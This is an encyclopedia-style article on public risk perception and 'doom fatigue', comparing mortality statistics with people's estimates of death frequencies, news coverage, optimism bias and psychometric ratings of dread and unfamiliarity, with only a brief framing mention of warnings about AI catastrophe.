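# Public risk perception and doom fatigue: dramatic hazards, everyday deaths and warnings of AI catastrophe

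## What it means to rank risks, and what people die of

Risk perception is the study of how people judge hazards, including how many lives they think a hazard takes, how dangerous they consider it, how much it frightens them, and what they want governments to do about it. The field took shape around 1970, during arguments over nuclear power, and two claims associated with it are now widely known. The first is that people misrank hazards, fearing rare and dramatic ones such as nuclear war or a plane crash too much and ordinary killers such as heart disease too little. The second is that people tire of doom and stop listening if they hear often enough that catastrophe is near. People now apply both claims to warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, sometimes to dismiss the warnings and sometimes to explain why nobody heeds them.

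### The death counts

Anyone who says that people misrank hazards needs a correct ranking for comparison, and usually takes it from mortality statistics. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) counts 3,094,593 US deaths in 2025. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) gives a world total of 61 million for 2023, the latest year available. The Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP), a think tank in Sydney, publishes a yearly tally for terrorism, with figures for single countries in *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) and a summary of world figures in *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026). IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts deaths on board commercial flights. For nuclear weapons, *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Wellerstein, 2020) compares the available estimates.

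| Cause of death | Deaths | Place and year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 694,708 | United States, 2025 | Ahmad and colleagues |
| Cancer | 622,832 | United States, 2025 | Ahmad and colleagues |
| Unintentional injuries | 184,265 | United States, 2025 | Ahmad and colleagues |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 56,511 | United States, 2025 | Ahmad and colleagues |
| Terrorism | 28 | United States, 2025 | *Global Terrorism Index 2026* |
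| Ischaemic heart disease | 9.5 million | World, 2023 | WHO |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | World, 2023 | WHO |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million | World, 2023 | WHO |
| Lower respiratory infections | 2.7 million | World, 2023 | WHO |
| Terrorism | 5,582 | World, 2025 | IEP |
| Commercial aviation (on board) | 394 | World, 2025 | IATA |
| Nuclear weapons in war | 110,000 to 210,000 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Wellerstein |

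In the United States in 2025, heart disease killed about 25,000 people for each person killed by terrorists, even though it was the worst year for terrorism there since 2019. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, which works out to roughly one death on board for every 12 million passengers. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Japan remains the only country to have suffered atomic bombings, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Hiroshima marks 81st anniversary of atomic bombing* (2026). Ischaemic heart disease, which comes from narrowed arteries, kills as many people worldwide in about eight days as those bombings did, even on the higher estimate of their toll.

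The range for 1945 is wide because its two ends come from different counts. US military teams in the 1940s estimated about 70,000 dead in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. Japanese and international scientists re-estimated the toll in the 1970s, adding people the earlier teams had missed, such as Korean forced labourers and commuters, and arrived at 140,000 and 70,000. News reports often give the higher pair without comment, as Yamaguchi (2026) did in the Associated Press report *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary*. Wellerstein sees no good way to choose between the two pairs and no reason to think that their average is any better.

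Judging fears by a single year's death counts can mislead badly about catastrophes. By WHO's estimates, covid-19 directly caused 5.3 million deaths in 2020 and 9.4 million in 2021, when it was the world's leading cause of death. By 2023 it had dropped to fourteenth, with 0.9 million. Someone who used the latest statistics in 2019 to rank a new pandemic far below diabetes would have been wrong about the next two years. A few events can also dominate a year's deaths in aviation, though on a much smaller scale. Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, account for over 77 per cent of the deaths on board in 2025, and that year's total was about twice the five-year average of 198.

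The ranking of risks also depends on where people live. Only about one per cent of the world's terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries in conflict. Terrorists killed 846 people that year in Burkina Faso, which has less than a tenth of the population of the United States, so "terrorism is too rare to worry about" is sound advice in Ohio but not in the Sahel. In low-income countries the leading cause of death is lower respiratory infections, not heart disease, and seven of the ten leading causes are communicable diseases.

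The ranking also depends on how statisticians group causes. "Unintentional injuries" includes car crashes, falls and drug overdoses, which few people would think of as one hazard. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), an Our World in Data article comparing American deaths with news coverage, first counted overdoses twice, once under their own name and once among accidents. Our World in Data corrected this small error in the chart three days later. A hazard's rank can change when someone splits or merges a category, and survey respondents can't know which grouping the researcher has in mind.

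None of this closes a gap of 25,000 to one, but it does mean that figures on what people die of describe one place over one period and are least informative about rare, very large events.

### Where the two claims come from

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" in the journal *Science* in 1969. He tried to work out from existing records how much risk a society will accept in return for a benefit. For each activity, he estimated the number of deaths per person per hour of exposure and put a money value on the benefit, using what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income. He separated activities that people choose, such as skiing, hunting and smoking, from those that society more or less imposes on them, such as the supply of electricity.

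At a similar level of benefit, Starr found, people put up with voluntary risks about a thousand times as great as involuntary ones. Within each group the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit:

risk accepted ∝ (benefit)³

so that an activity worth twice as much to people could be about eight times as deadly before they turned against it. The ordinary death rate from disease seemed to serve as a rough ceiling.

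Starr assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a tolerable balance of risks and benefits, and treated the accident record as evidence of what people want. On that reading, a skier who objects to a power station is not misjudging the numbers but holding risks that other people impose to a stricter standard. Starr is nevertheless often cited as an early authority for the view that the public gets risk wrong. The assumption is weak because death rates are evidence of what people want only if they knew the risk and could have done something else. A miner in a town with one employer may have had neither the knowledge nor the choice. Starr also acknowledged that deaths are only part of the harm, and that a full analysis would have to include disability and other costs.

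Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's relationships, contrasted the analysis of recorded statistics with psychometric surveys, which ask people directly. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, ran such surveys with colleagues during the 1970s. In a study published in 1978, they had people estimate how many Americans die of each of several dozen causes. In separate work, they had people rate hazards for riskiness and for qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary. The claim that people misrank hazards comes mostly from this research. Retellings have tended to merge the two kinds of result into a single story, in which people are afraid of the wrong things because they have the numbers wrong. But the researchers asked different questions in the two lines of work, and an answer to one is not evidence about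 the other.

The claim that people tire of doom has no founding study of this sort. Its best-known version is Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf.

### Estimating, rating, worrying and choosing

Studies of how people "rank risks" measure at least four different things. A frequency judgement is a person's estimate of how many people a cause kills in a year. It has a right answer, within the error of the statistics. Rated riskiness is how risky a person says a hazard is on a scale, such as 0 to 100, and it need not follow the number of deaths they expect. Worry is how concerned or afraid people say they are when an interviewer asks about a named hazard. Priority is where people place an issue among everything they want acted on, or whether they mention it unprompted.

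Suppose an interviewer asks a reasonably well-informed American how many people in the country died of influenza and pneumonia last year, and how many died in a nuclear war. The respondent guesses 50,000 for the first, which is close to the official count for 2025, and correctly answers none for the second. The interviewer then asks how risky each one is, and the respondent gives influenza 30 out of 100 and nuclear war 95. When asked about worry, the respondent reports worrying a good deal about nuclear war but not about influenza, having had it several times and recovered. Finally, the interviewer asks an open question about what the government should deal with first, and the respondent says the cost of housing.

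These answers don't contradict each other. The rating of 95 is extreme, but it isn't a mistake about deaths, because the question wasn't about deaths. The respondent may have been thinking of how bad a nuclear war would be, or of the next fifty years rather than the past year. The answer about housing doesn't show that the fear was insincere. Researchers would report that the public is accurate if they had only the first two answers, but might report that it is irrational if they had only the ratings.

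Popular arguments that people misrank risks often mix these measures. Our World in Data cites several surveys to argue that a skewed picture of the world has consequences. In one, from 2024, 33 per cent of Americans who often get local crime news were "extremely concerned" about crime affecting them or their family, against 10 per cent of those who rarely get it. This measures worry, and the link could run either way, since worried people may seek out crime news. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime rates fell a lot over the period. That is close to a judgement of frequency, and the public was plainly wrong. The article also points out that nearly six in ten Americans regard international terrorism as a critical threat to the United States, where terrorists killed 16 people in 2023. But calling something a critical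 threat to the country is different from estimating how many people it killed last year or will kill next year. A person could know the figure of 16 and still give that answer because they are thinking of an attack that has not happened yet.

Someone who rates nuclear war above influenza may be thinking partly of expected deaths, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given year and would kill 100 million Americans, the expected deaths would be 100,000 a year. That is more than influenza and pneumonia cause, even though the actual count would be zero in almost every year. Both inputs are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real probability. Still, mortality tables alone are not enough to determine whether this person has made an error.

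Much of the later research tries to explain why people's answers differ from the death counts, and it uses four main terms. Dread is the group of rated qualities (uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary) that best predicts how risky people call a hazard. Unfamiliarity, or "unknown risk" in the literature, is a second group (new, unobservable, delayed in its effects, poorly understood). Availability means judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. The affect heuristic is a similar short cut, in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits from the good or bad feeling it evokes. Availability, if it works as described, should raise frequency judgements for dramatic causes of death (sensational or violent ones such as homicide and tornadoes) and lower them for quiet ones such as diabetes. Dread concerns rated riskiness, so it could be strong even in people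 who estimate every death count correctly.

### What "doom fatigue" could mean

"Doom fatigue" is a popular phrase with no agreed definition or standard scale. People use it for several claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. One is that people stop reading or watching after many warnings. Another is that each new warning persuades people less than the last. A third is that warnings still reach and convince people but no longer frighten them. A fourth, which campaigners perhaps fear most, is that people stay frightened but do nothing because they have concluded that nothing will help.

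Claims that people have become less attentive to a risk, less convinced of it or less willing to act on it need different evidence. A fall in readership for articles about nuclear war would support the claim about attention, but it wouldn't show whether those who stopped reading had changed their minds. A poll showing steady belief would be evidence against a loss of conviction, but people could still have become less willing to act.

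It also matters whether the earlier warnings failed. The false-alarm effect is a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings were not followed by the event, as when a town evacuates for a hurricane that turns away. A repeated warning can also be true every time, like the one a smoker hears for forty years. Warnings of nuclear war or AI catastrophe fit neither case neatly, since most of them give no date. Another year without a catastrophe is little evidence against a warning that one could happen, though it may well feel like a refutation.

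Concern can also fade because people forget, rather than because they tire of warnings. Hiroshima's mayor warns about nuclear weapons every August, at a ceremony that in 2026 marked the 81st anniversary of the bombing. Survivors worry about fading memories, Yamaguchi reported; 91,105 of them remain, at an average age above 86, and the youngest were too small in 1945 to recall the attack clearly. If public concern declines as they die, the cause would be forgetting, and more frequent reminders might help, whereas they would make matters worse with a tired audience. Japanese local politics shows little sign of fatigue so far. After reports that the government might relax its rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country, at least 128 local assemblies had by August 2026 urged parliament to keep the country's non-nuclear principles, a number that Xinhua, citing the newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun*,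 described as a record. They were responding to a proposal under consideration, however, and people who have stopped listening to general warnings may still react to a proposal like that.

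## Estimates of how often things kill, compared with statistics and the news

Researchers can directly check people's estimates of how often things kill against death certificates. The standard source is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which reports a set of experiments. Textbooks usually cite it as showing that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones, and attribute these errors to the news, which is full of dramatic deaths. Later researchers have confirmed that the news overrepresents dramatic deaths, but they have had much more trouble finding the same skew in people's estimates.

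### The 1978 experiments

Lichtenstein and colleagues listed 41 causes of death, ranging from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to heart disease, which then killed about 738,000 Americans a year. They included a few broad totals, such as "all accidents", and left out obscure causes and any whose toll varied widely from year to year.

In the first experiment, 111 students at the University of Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, a well-informed civic group, judged which cause in each of 106 pairs was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. The students picked the right cause 71 per cent of the time and the League members 77 per cent. Most people could usually identify the more common cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. But some errors were very large.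 Strokes killed nearly twice as many people as all accidents combined, but only one student in five thought strokes killed more, and the students' average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

Another 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause directly. To give them a starting point, the researchers told 40 of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000.

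Estimates rose with the true numbers, but far too slowly, so people tended to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Botulism killed about two Americans a year, but the average estimate from the group given the car figure was 379. The same group's average for heart disease was 25,900, less than a twenty-eighth of the real toll. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few extreme guesses.

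The points also scattered around the curve, and the pattern was similar for both groups. Botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, car accidents and cancer were among the causes well above the curve, which Lichtenstein and colleagues called "sensational events". Asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stroke and heart disease were below it and seemed to be "undramatic, quiet killers".

This is the source of the popular version, which omits that "overestimated" here means relative to the flat curve, not relative to the true number of deaths. The 1978 students underestimated deaths from both homicide and cancer. One group put homicide at 8,441 deaths a year and the other at 3,691, when the real figure was 18,860. They put cancer at about a seventh of its actual toll.

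### Tornadoes and asthma

One pair shows how the two patterns combine. Asthma killed about 21 times as many Americans as tornadoes did.

| | Tornado deaths | Asthma deaths | Asthma deaths per tornado death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | 90 | 1,886 | 21 |
| Students comparing the pair | | | 0.36 |
| League members comparing the pair | | | 3.5 |
| Students told the car figure | 688 | 769 | 1.1 |
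| Students told the electrocution figure | 463 | 333 | 0.7 |

Only 42 per cent of the students who compared asthma with tornadoes chose asthma as the more common cause of death, and on average they thought tornadoes killed nearly three times as many people. Among the League members, 68 per cent chose correctly, but they still understated the ratio of asthma deaths to tornado deaths by a factor of six.

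Most of this error comes from the flatness of the curve rather than from drama. On the curve fitted to the answers of the students who had the car figure, a cause with the true toll of tornadoes would get an estimate of about 380, and a cause with the true toll of asthma about 1,180. Flattening alone therefore reduces the ratio from 21 to about 3. The remaining drop, from 3 to 1.1, comes from the students' particular feelings about tornadoes and asthma, or whatever else raised the tornado estimate above the curve and lowered the asthma estimate below it.

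Lightning killed 107 people a year, about as many as tornadoes did. The same students estimated 128, and they judged tornadoes to be more than five times as deadly as lightning. Drama doesn't seem to explain this in any simple way, since death by lightning is dramatic too.

### Why the curve is flat

A flat curve need not mean that fear or the news has distorted anybody's beliefs. It can come from uncertainty alone. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, the line that best predicts one from the other has the slope

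slope = correlation × (spread of guesses ÷ spread of true values)

with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose people's guesses are as widely spread as the true death tolls and correlate with them at 0.8. The slope is then 0.8, and a cause that kills 100 times as many people as the typical cause gets, on average, a guess of only about 40 times. A cause that kills a hundredth as many gets a guess of about a fortieth. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it would appear even if nobody had the slightest prejudice for or against any cause of death.

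Regression also works in the other direction. In the same example, causes that people guess kill 100 times the typical number really kill only about 40 times that number, so a researcher who starts from the guesses would conclude that people exaggerate common causes. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested this on estimates that 45 people in Germany had made for the 1978 list. Predicting estimates from true deaths produced the familiar pattern, with rare causes overestimated and common ones underestimated, but predicting true deaths from estimates reversed it. They also calculated how often random variation between people would lead someone to pick the wrong cause in each of the 106 pairs. For 82 of the pairs, their calculation predicted more mistakes than people made.

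Hertwig and colleagues acknowledged that regression doesn't explain everything, because the two lines were not mirror images. It also doesn't fully explain the 1978 averages. The true tolls ranged from one death to 1.7 million, but the average estimates in the group given the car figure ranged only from 38 to about 87,000, a narrower range than imperfect correlation alone would produce. Some people may avoid writing very large numbers, or sensibly guess towards the middle when they don't know.

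The reference number probably accounts for some of this compression. People who are given a figure tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Students given the car figure of 50,000 made higher estimates than those given the electrocution figure of 1,000 for 34 of the 41 causes. The electrocution group tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 250 people a year and underestimate those that killed more, while in the car group the switch came at around 800. So for a cause that killed 500 people a year, the electrocution group tended to guess too low and the car group too high.

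### What the news covers

Neither regression nor anchoring explains why tornadoes lie above the curve and asthma below it. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected availability: news coverage made some causes of death easier to recall. They went through 184 days of the *Eugene Register-Guard*, the students' local newspaper, from 1975 and counted 36 reported deaths from tornadoes and one from asthma. The newspaper reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was more common. It never reported diabetes or breast cancer as a cause of death. People tended to overestimate, relative to the curve, the causes that the newspaper reported most often.

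Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic extended the comparison to a second newspaper in 1979 and found similar results. According to the passage quoted in *Charting Death*, a web project that repeated the exercise with newer data, there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from all diseases combined, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. In the same passage, the number of deaths from disease is almost 1,000 times the number from homicide. The death rates in the 1978 study give a ratio of about 92, so the larger figure looks like an error by a factor of ten.

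Our World in Data made a similar count for 2023, using the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 per cent of deaths but 7 per cent of coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of it. Coverage was surprisingly similar across the three outlets, given their political differences.

The analysis covered 15 causes, which together make up about 76 per cent of American deaths. The 56 per cent is a share of deaths from those causes, or roughly 43 per cent of all deaths. The coverage figures are shares of the articles that mention at least one of the 15 causes more than once, not of everything the outlets published.

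The most extreme figure, for terrorism, is also the least reliable. Terrorism's share of coverage in the *New York Times* was over 18,000 times its share of deaths, but the deaths are those of the 16 people whom terrorists killed in the United States, while the articles include reports on terrorism in conflicts anywhere in the world, presumably including much of the reporting on the Hamas attack on Israel that October. The ratio for homicide, 43, may also be overstated, because the search terms included "assault" and "shooting" and so could match stories in which nobody died. Coverage of heart disease may be undercounted, because the published search contains a misspelling ("hease", apparently for "disease"). None of these problems could plausibly reverse the overall pattern. When Our World in Data repeated the searches on more than 200 American outlets, the shares were similar, with somewhat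 more coverage of cancer and slightly less of terrorism.

Newspapers aren't obviously wrong to give common causes of death little coverage. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a daily story about it would hardly change. The skew in coverage matters here only if readers use it to judge how often things happen.

### How coverage might spread concern

The best-known account of how coverage affects the public is the social amplification of risk, which the geographer Roger Kasperson and several colleagues, including Slovic, proposed in 1988. They compared the spread of information about a risk to a signal passing through relay stations. Most people hear about an accident or a scientific finding through journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, who select parts of the message, add an interpretation and strengthen or weaken it as they pass it on. People then respond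 by avoiding a product, selling a house or demanding a new rule. These responses have costs of their own and become news themselves, so the consequences can spread far beyond the people the original event harmed. The usual example is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, which caused no immediate deaths but did lasting damage to the nuclear industry.

The same chain can also weaken a signal, which is how the account explains why some hazards that kill many people worry few. This flexibility is a weakness, because strong concern can be read as amplification and weak concern as attenuation. Almost any outcome then fits the account, unless someone predicts beforehand which hazards will be amplified and which attenuated.

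Social amplification is mainly about worry, rated riskiness and public reactions, so the claim that news distorts people's estimates of how often things kill needs its own evidence. For decades, nearly everyone who made that claim cited the 1978 study.

### Pachur's test of the link

Lichtenstein and colleagues looked at which causes lay furthest from the curve and described what those causes seemed to have in common, but they never tested statistically whether dramatic and quiet causes differed. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test on the original data and on every suitable replication he could find.

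He searched the Web of Science, a citation database, for articles that had cited the 1978 study by April 2023, and asked for unpublished data through the mailing list of the main society for research on judgement and decisions. A dataset qualified if it covered at least 20 of the 41 causes and included both people's frequency judgements and some measure of media coverage. Only two of the 816 articles he found qualified. Their datasets were a German one from Hertwig and colleagues (45 people) and a Swiss one that Pachur and two co-authors had published in 2012 (85 people). With the original American data (74 people), he had three datasets.

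Pachur used remarks in the 1978 paper and in Combs and Slovic's paper to classify 22 causes of death as dramatic and 17 as quiet. He left suicide and deaths in pregnancy and childbirth unclassified. As a check, he had 250 Americans rate how dramatic they found each cause, from 1 to 9.

To measure distortion he used ranks. Each cause got a relative rank,

relative rank = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of causes − 1)

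so that the rarest cause scores 0 and the most common scores 1. He calculated this from the death statistics, from people's estimates and from media coverage, and then subtracted the first from each of the others. In the 1978 statistics tornadoes come tenth from the bottom of the 41 causes, which gives 9 ÷ 40, or 0.225, and asthma scores 0.5. In the estimates of the students who had the car figure, tornadoes score 0.325 and asthma 0.375. Tornadoes have therefore moved up by 0.1 and asthma down by 0.125.

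Pachur then tested whether dramatic causes had moved up more than quiet ones, allowing for how common each cause really was. He reported the results as Bayes factors. A factor of 8 means the data are eight times as probable if drama makes a difference as if it doesn't. A factor of one eighth means the reverse, and anything between a third and 3 is weak evidence either way. In each cell below, the first number uses the sorting into dramatic and quiet causes, and the second uses the 250 people's ratings.

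| Dataset | People | Does drama distort media coverage? | Does drama distort people's estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747; 28,120 | 8.2; 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9; 62 | 0.22; 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941; 19,907 | 0.22; 0.07 |
| All three together | 204 | 2,430; 210,914 | 0.14; 0.20 |

News coverage favoured dramatic causes of death in all three countries, although the German evidence is weak under the simple sorting. People's estimates favoured them only in the original American data. The German and Swiss data pointed to no difference. The pooled data did too, with odds of about seven to one using the sorting and five to one using the ratings. In the pooled data, drama had about eight times as large an effect on coverage as on estimates.

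Even the American result is somewhat suspect, because the sorting was partly circular. Lichtenstein and colleagues called certain causes of death undramatic after seeing that people had underestimated them, so the sorting was bound to fit the data. That is why stomach cancer counts as undramatic in Pachur's analysis while lung and breast cancer count as dramatic. The fresh ratings avoid this problem and still gave a factor of 6.2, so the pattern in those data is probably real, but it hasn't turned up reliably since.

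Deaths among people they knew did predict participants' estimates. In all three studies, participants had also reported which causes had killed their relatives, friends or acquaintances. When Pachur entered these deaths in the same model as media coverage, the Bayes factor was about 120 for the deaths and 0.17 for coverage, or roughly six to one against any link between coverage and estimates. Relying on acquaintances is quite a good strategy. One person's circle is small, but news editors haven't selected the deaths in it. In each country, the ranking of causes within people's own circles followed the national statistics more closely than the ranking in the media did, and people didn't recall dramatic deaths among their acquaintances disproportionately often.

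This doesn't rule out availability, which has been tested separately in the laboratory. People may well be judging by the cases that come to mind, but drawing on cases from their own lives and discounting those from the news. This also fits an otherwise puzzling result from 1978. In two further studies, Lichtenstein and colleagues warned students that publicity and vividness could mislead them and asked them to correct for it. In one, the students saw earlier participants' wrong answers and tried to improve on them. Those who had been warned succeeded 54 per cent of the time, and those who had not succeeded 52 per cent of the time. If publicity was not the main source of the errors, correcting for it would have helped little.

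The null result may be limited in two ways. First, Pachur analysed averages over all participants, because the individual answers from 1978 are not available, and averages can hide differences between people. The German and Swiss researchers had also looked at individuals, however, and reached similar conclusions. Second, ranks ignore errors that leave the order of causes unchanged, so someone who estimated deaths from terrorism at a thousand times the real number but still ranked it last would show no distortion. Pachur replies that ranks were sensitive enough to detect the effect in the American data, which is a fair point but doesn't settle the question.

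Eight further datasets contained people's estimates but no measure of media coverage. None of them gave even moderate evidence that drama inflates estimates, and more than half of the tests gave moderate evidence that it doesn't. But when Pachur pooled all eleven datasets, the Bayes factors of 0.40 and 0.67 were inconclusive, and the drama ratings had a small effect that was distinguishable from zero. A slight bias towards dramatic causes is still possible, but the large one described in textbooks looks unlikely.

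Pachur also limited the finding to frequency judgements. He left open whether the news changes how risky people consider a hazard, and the studies he cites on this conflict. One found differences between Americans and Hungarians that matched the coverage in each country, while another followed people over time and found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk. All of this work concerns causes of death with fairly steady tolls and good statistics, because the 1978 list left out anything whose toll varied greatly from year to year. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the biases they found might be even stronger for hazards without such statistics, such as nuclear waste and genetic engineering. Their method could not test this, because there were no correct figures to compare people's estimates with.

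### The Ipsos survey

For the 2020 edition of its *Perils of Perception* series, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries what share of deaths in their country came from various causes. On average, they underestimated the share from cancer and cardiovascular disease and overestimated the share from transport injuries, violence and drug use.

Differences in how common the causes are could produce this worldwide pattern on their own, even though it resembles the textbook bias towards dramatic causes. People underestimated the most common causes on the list and overestimated much rarer ones, as they would if their estimates varied less than the true figures. The response format also encourages overestimates of rare causes, because when the true answer is a fraction of one per cent, a respondent has almost no room to guess too low and nearly the whole scale to guess too high. To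 separate the effect of drama from that of rarity, a survey would need dramatic and quiet causes that kill similar numbers of people, and the Ipsos list has few such pairs.

### Do people know the risks of their own age group?

Most participants in these studies have been students, whose peers seldom die of strokes. The economists Daniel Benjamin and William Dougan argued in 1997 that this explains much of the apparent bias. Information takes effort to collect, so people learn about the risks that matter to them, and a 20-year-old who thinks car crashes kill far more people than diabetes is roughly right about 20-year-olds. Hakes and Viscusi, in *Dead Reckoning* (2004), summarised similar evidence from earlier analyses, which found that people's beliefs about a cause of death depended strongly on how many years of life it takes and how relevant it was to their own age group.

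In an experiment published in 2001, Benjamin, Dougan and David Buschena asked students to estimate the number of deaths from each cause, first in the whole population and then in their own age group. The estimates for their own age group were close to unbiased, though students somewhat overestimated deaths from the rarest causes.

Armantier (2006), in *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*, suspected that the order of the questions had produced this. He recruited six groups of 35 students at Stony Brook University and varied which questions they answered and in what order. A slope summarises their accuracy, where 1 means estimates rise one for one with real deaths and 0 means they don't rise at all. The slope was 0.20 for students who estimated only deaths in their own age group, and 0.85 for those who estimated national deaths first.

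The likely reason is anchoring again. National figures are much larger than those for one age group, so students who have just written them down start high and don't come down far enough. This happens to cancel their usual underestimation of common causes. When Armantier put the age-group questions first, the bias returned. When he had students estimate national deaths and then deaths among people aged 40 to 44, their estimates for that group looked almost as accurate as other students' estimates for their own age group.

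But Benjamin and Dougan were partly right. Students who judged only their own age group ranked the causes of death more accurately than those who judged the whole population or the older group, and they agreed more with one another. They seem to know roughly which causes kill the most people their age, but not how many people each one kills. That fits Pachur's result, since most of a student's friends are also about 20.

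### Whether it will happen to me

Someone who can estimate deaths in a population may still misjudge their own chances. In a study published in 1980, Neil Weinstein, a psychologist at Rutgers University, asked 258 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 good and bad events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves less likely than their classmates to experience the bad events and more likely to experience the good ones. Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism, because the students in a class can't all have better chances than the class average.

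The argument is weaker for rare misfortunes. Suppose a disease will strike 5 people in 100, and everyone knows whether they will get it. Then 95 people can truthfully say that their risk is below the average of 5 per cent. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn made this objection in 2011, and showed that the usual kinds of rating scale can make a group of people look optimistic even when they all judge their risk accurately. Many of the events in such studies are rare, so some of the reported optimism may be an artefact, though researchers still dispute how much.

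Smoking has been the most contested case, partly because how well smokers understand the risk affects what tobacco companies owe to people who fell ill. The economist Kip Viscusi used a 1985 telephone survey that asked about 3,000 Americans how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was about 43 overall and about 37 among smokers. Viscusi took the true figure to be between 5 and 10. He concluded that smokers overestimate the danger and that people who smoke anyway have made an informed choice.

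Slovic rejected that conclusion but mostly did not dispute the numbers. The survey question was about 100 smokers in general, and a person can believe that 37 of them will get cancer without expecting to be one of the 37. Smokers also take the risk one cigarette at a time. Slovic found that many young smokers saw little or no danger in the next cigarette, or in the first few years of smoking, and expected to stop before the harm built up, though many would not manage to. In a later survey, most smokers said they would not start smoking if they could choose again, which suggests that they had not weighed the risk correctly when they started.

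The figure of 43 is also doubtful as a measure of belief. The true answer was below 10 in 100, which left far more room to guess too high than too low, and the flat curve would predict a high answer whatever people thought of tobacco. Respondents may also have been thinking of all deaths from smoking, in which case 43 is not far from the truth. Smoking kills more people through heart disease and other illnesses than through lung cancer, and long-term studies of British doctors suggest that it kills about half of those who never quit. Slovic is more convincing about what smokers understood when they started, but the survey is still evidence against the simpler idea that people underestimate the risk of smoking because it is familiar and its deaths attract little attention.

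## Ratings of dread and familiarity

Someone who knows that cars kill far more people than nuclear power stations do may still call the power stations riskier. Psychometric researchers try to explain such answers by looking for qualities of a hazard that are associated with high ratings of risk, such as newness or lack of control.

### How a psychometric study works

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the best-known early study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, in 1978. Their participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, who rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. For *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the same list to American adults in 2013, keeping the original wording where they could.

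One group judged how risky each item was. They were asked to consider the risk of dying, rank the 30 items, give the least risky a score of 10 and score the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Another group judged benefits to society in the same way. Neither group had to say how many people each item kills.

Both groups then rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Four concern knowledge and time: whether the risk is new, whether death comes at once or later, how precisely science understands the risk, and how precisely the people exposed understand it. The other five are whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care can prevent death, whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people can think about the risk calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction".

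Next, the researchers average the ratings across participants, which leaves a table with 30 rows and nine columns. Many of the columns overlap. In 2013, the hazards that people thought least voluntary were mostly those they thought least controllable (a correlation of 0.80), and the risks that seemed obscure to the people exposed also seemed relatively obscure to science (0.85). Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace the nine columns with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between hazards as possible. A hazard's position on one of these factors is

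position = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉) ÷ constant

where each z is the hazard's rating on one quality, in standard deviations above or below the average hazard, each w is the weight of that quality, and the constant only sets the scale. On the dread factor in 2013, the largest weights were 0.90 for gut-level dread, −0.88 for controllability and 0.85 for killing many people at once. On the unfamiliarity factor, they were 0.98 for risks that the people exposed don't understand, 0.88 for newness and 0.85 for risks that science doesn't understand. The two factors preserved 84 per cent of the variation, against 80 per cent in 1978.

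### The map of hazards

The last step is to plot the hazards with one factor on each axis. "Perception of Risk", Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, made this map famous with a plot of 81 hazards. Nuclear war was at the extreme high end of dread but near the middle on unfamiliarity. Reactor accidents were high on both.

The 1978 list did not include nuclear weapons, so the 2013 results do not either. The positions below are calculated from Fox-Glassman and Weber's published ratings and weights, and are given in standard deviations from the average of the 30 hazards.

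| Hazard | Rated riskiness | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | +2.9 | +0.8 |
| Smoking | 56 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Cars | 50 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| X-rays | 20 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
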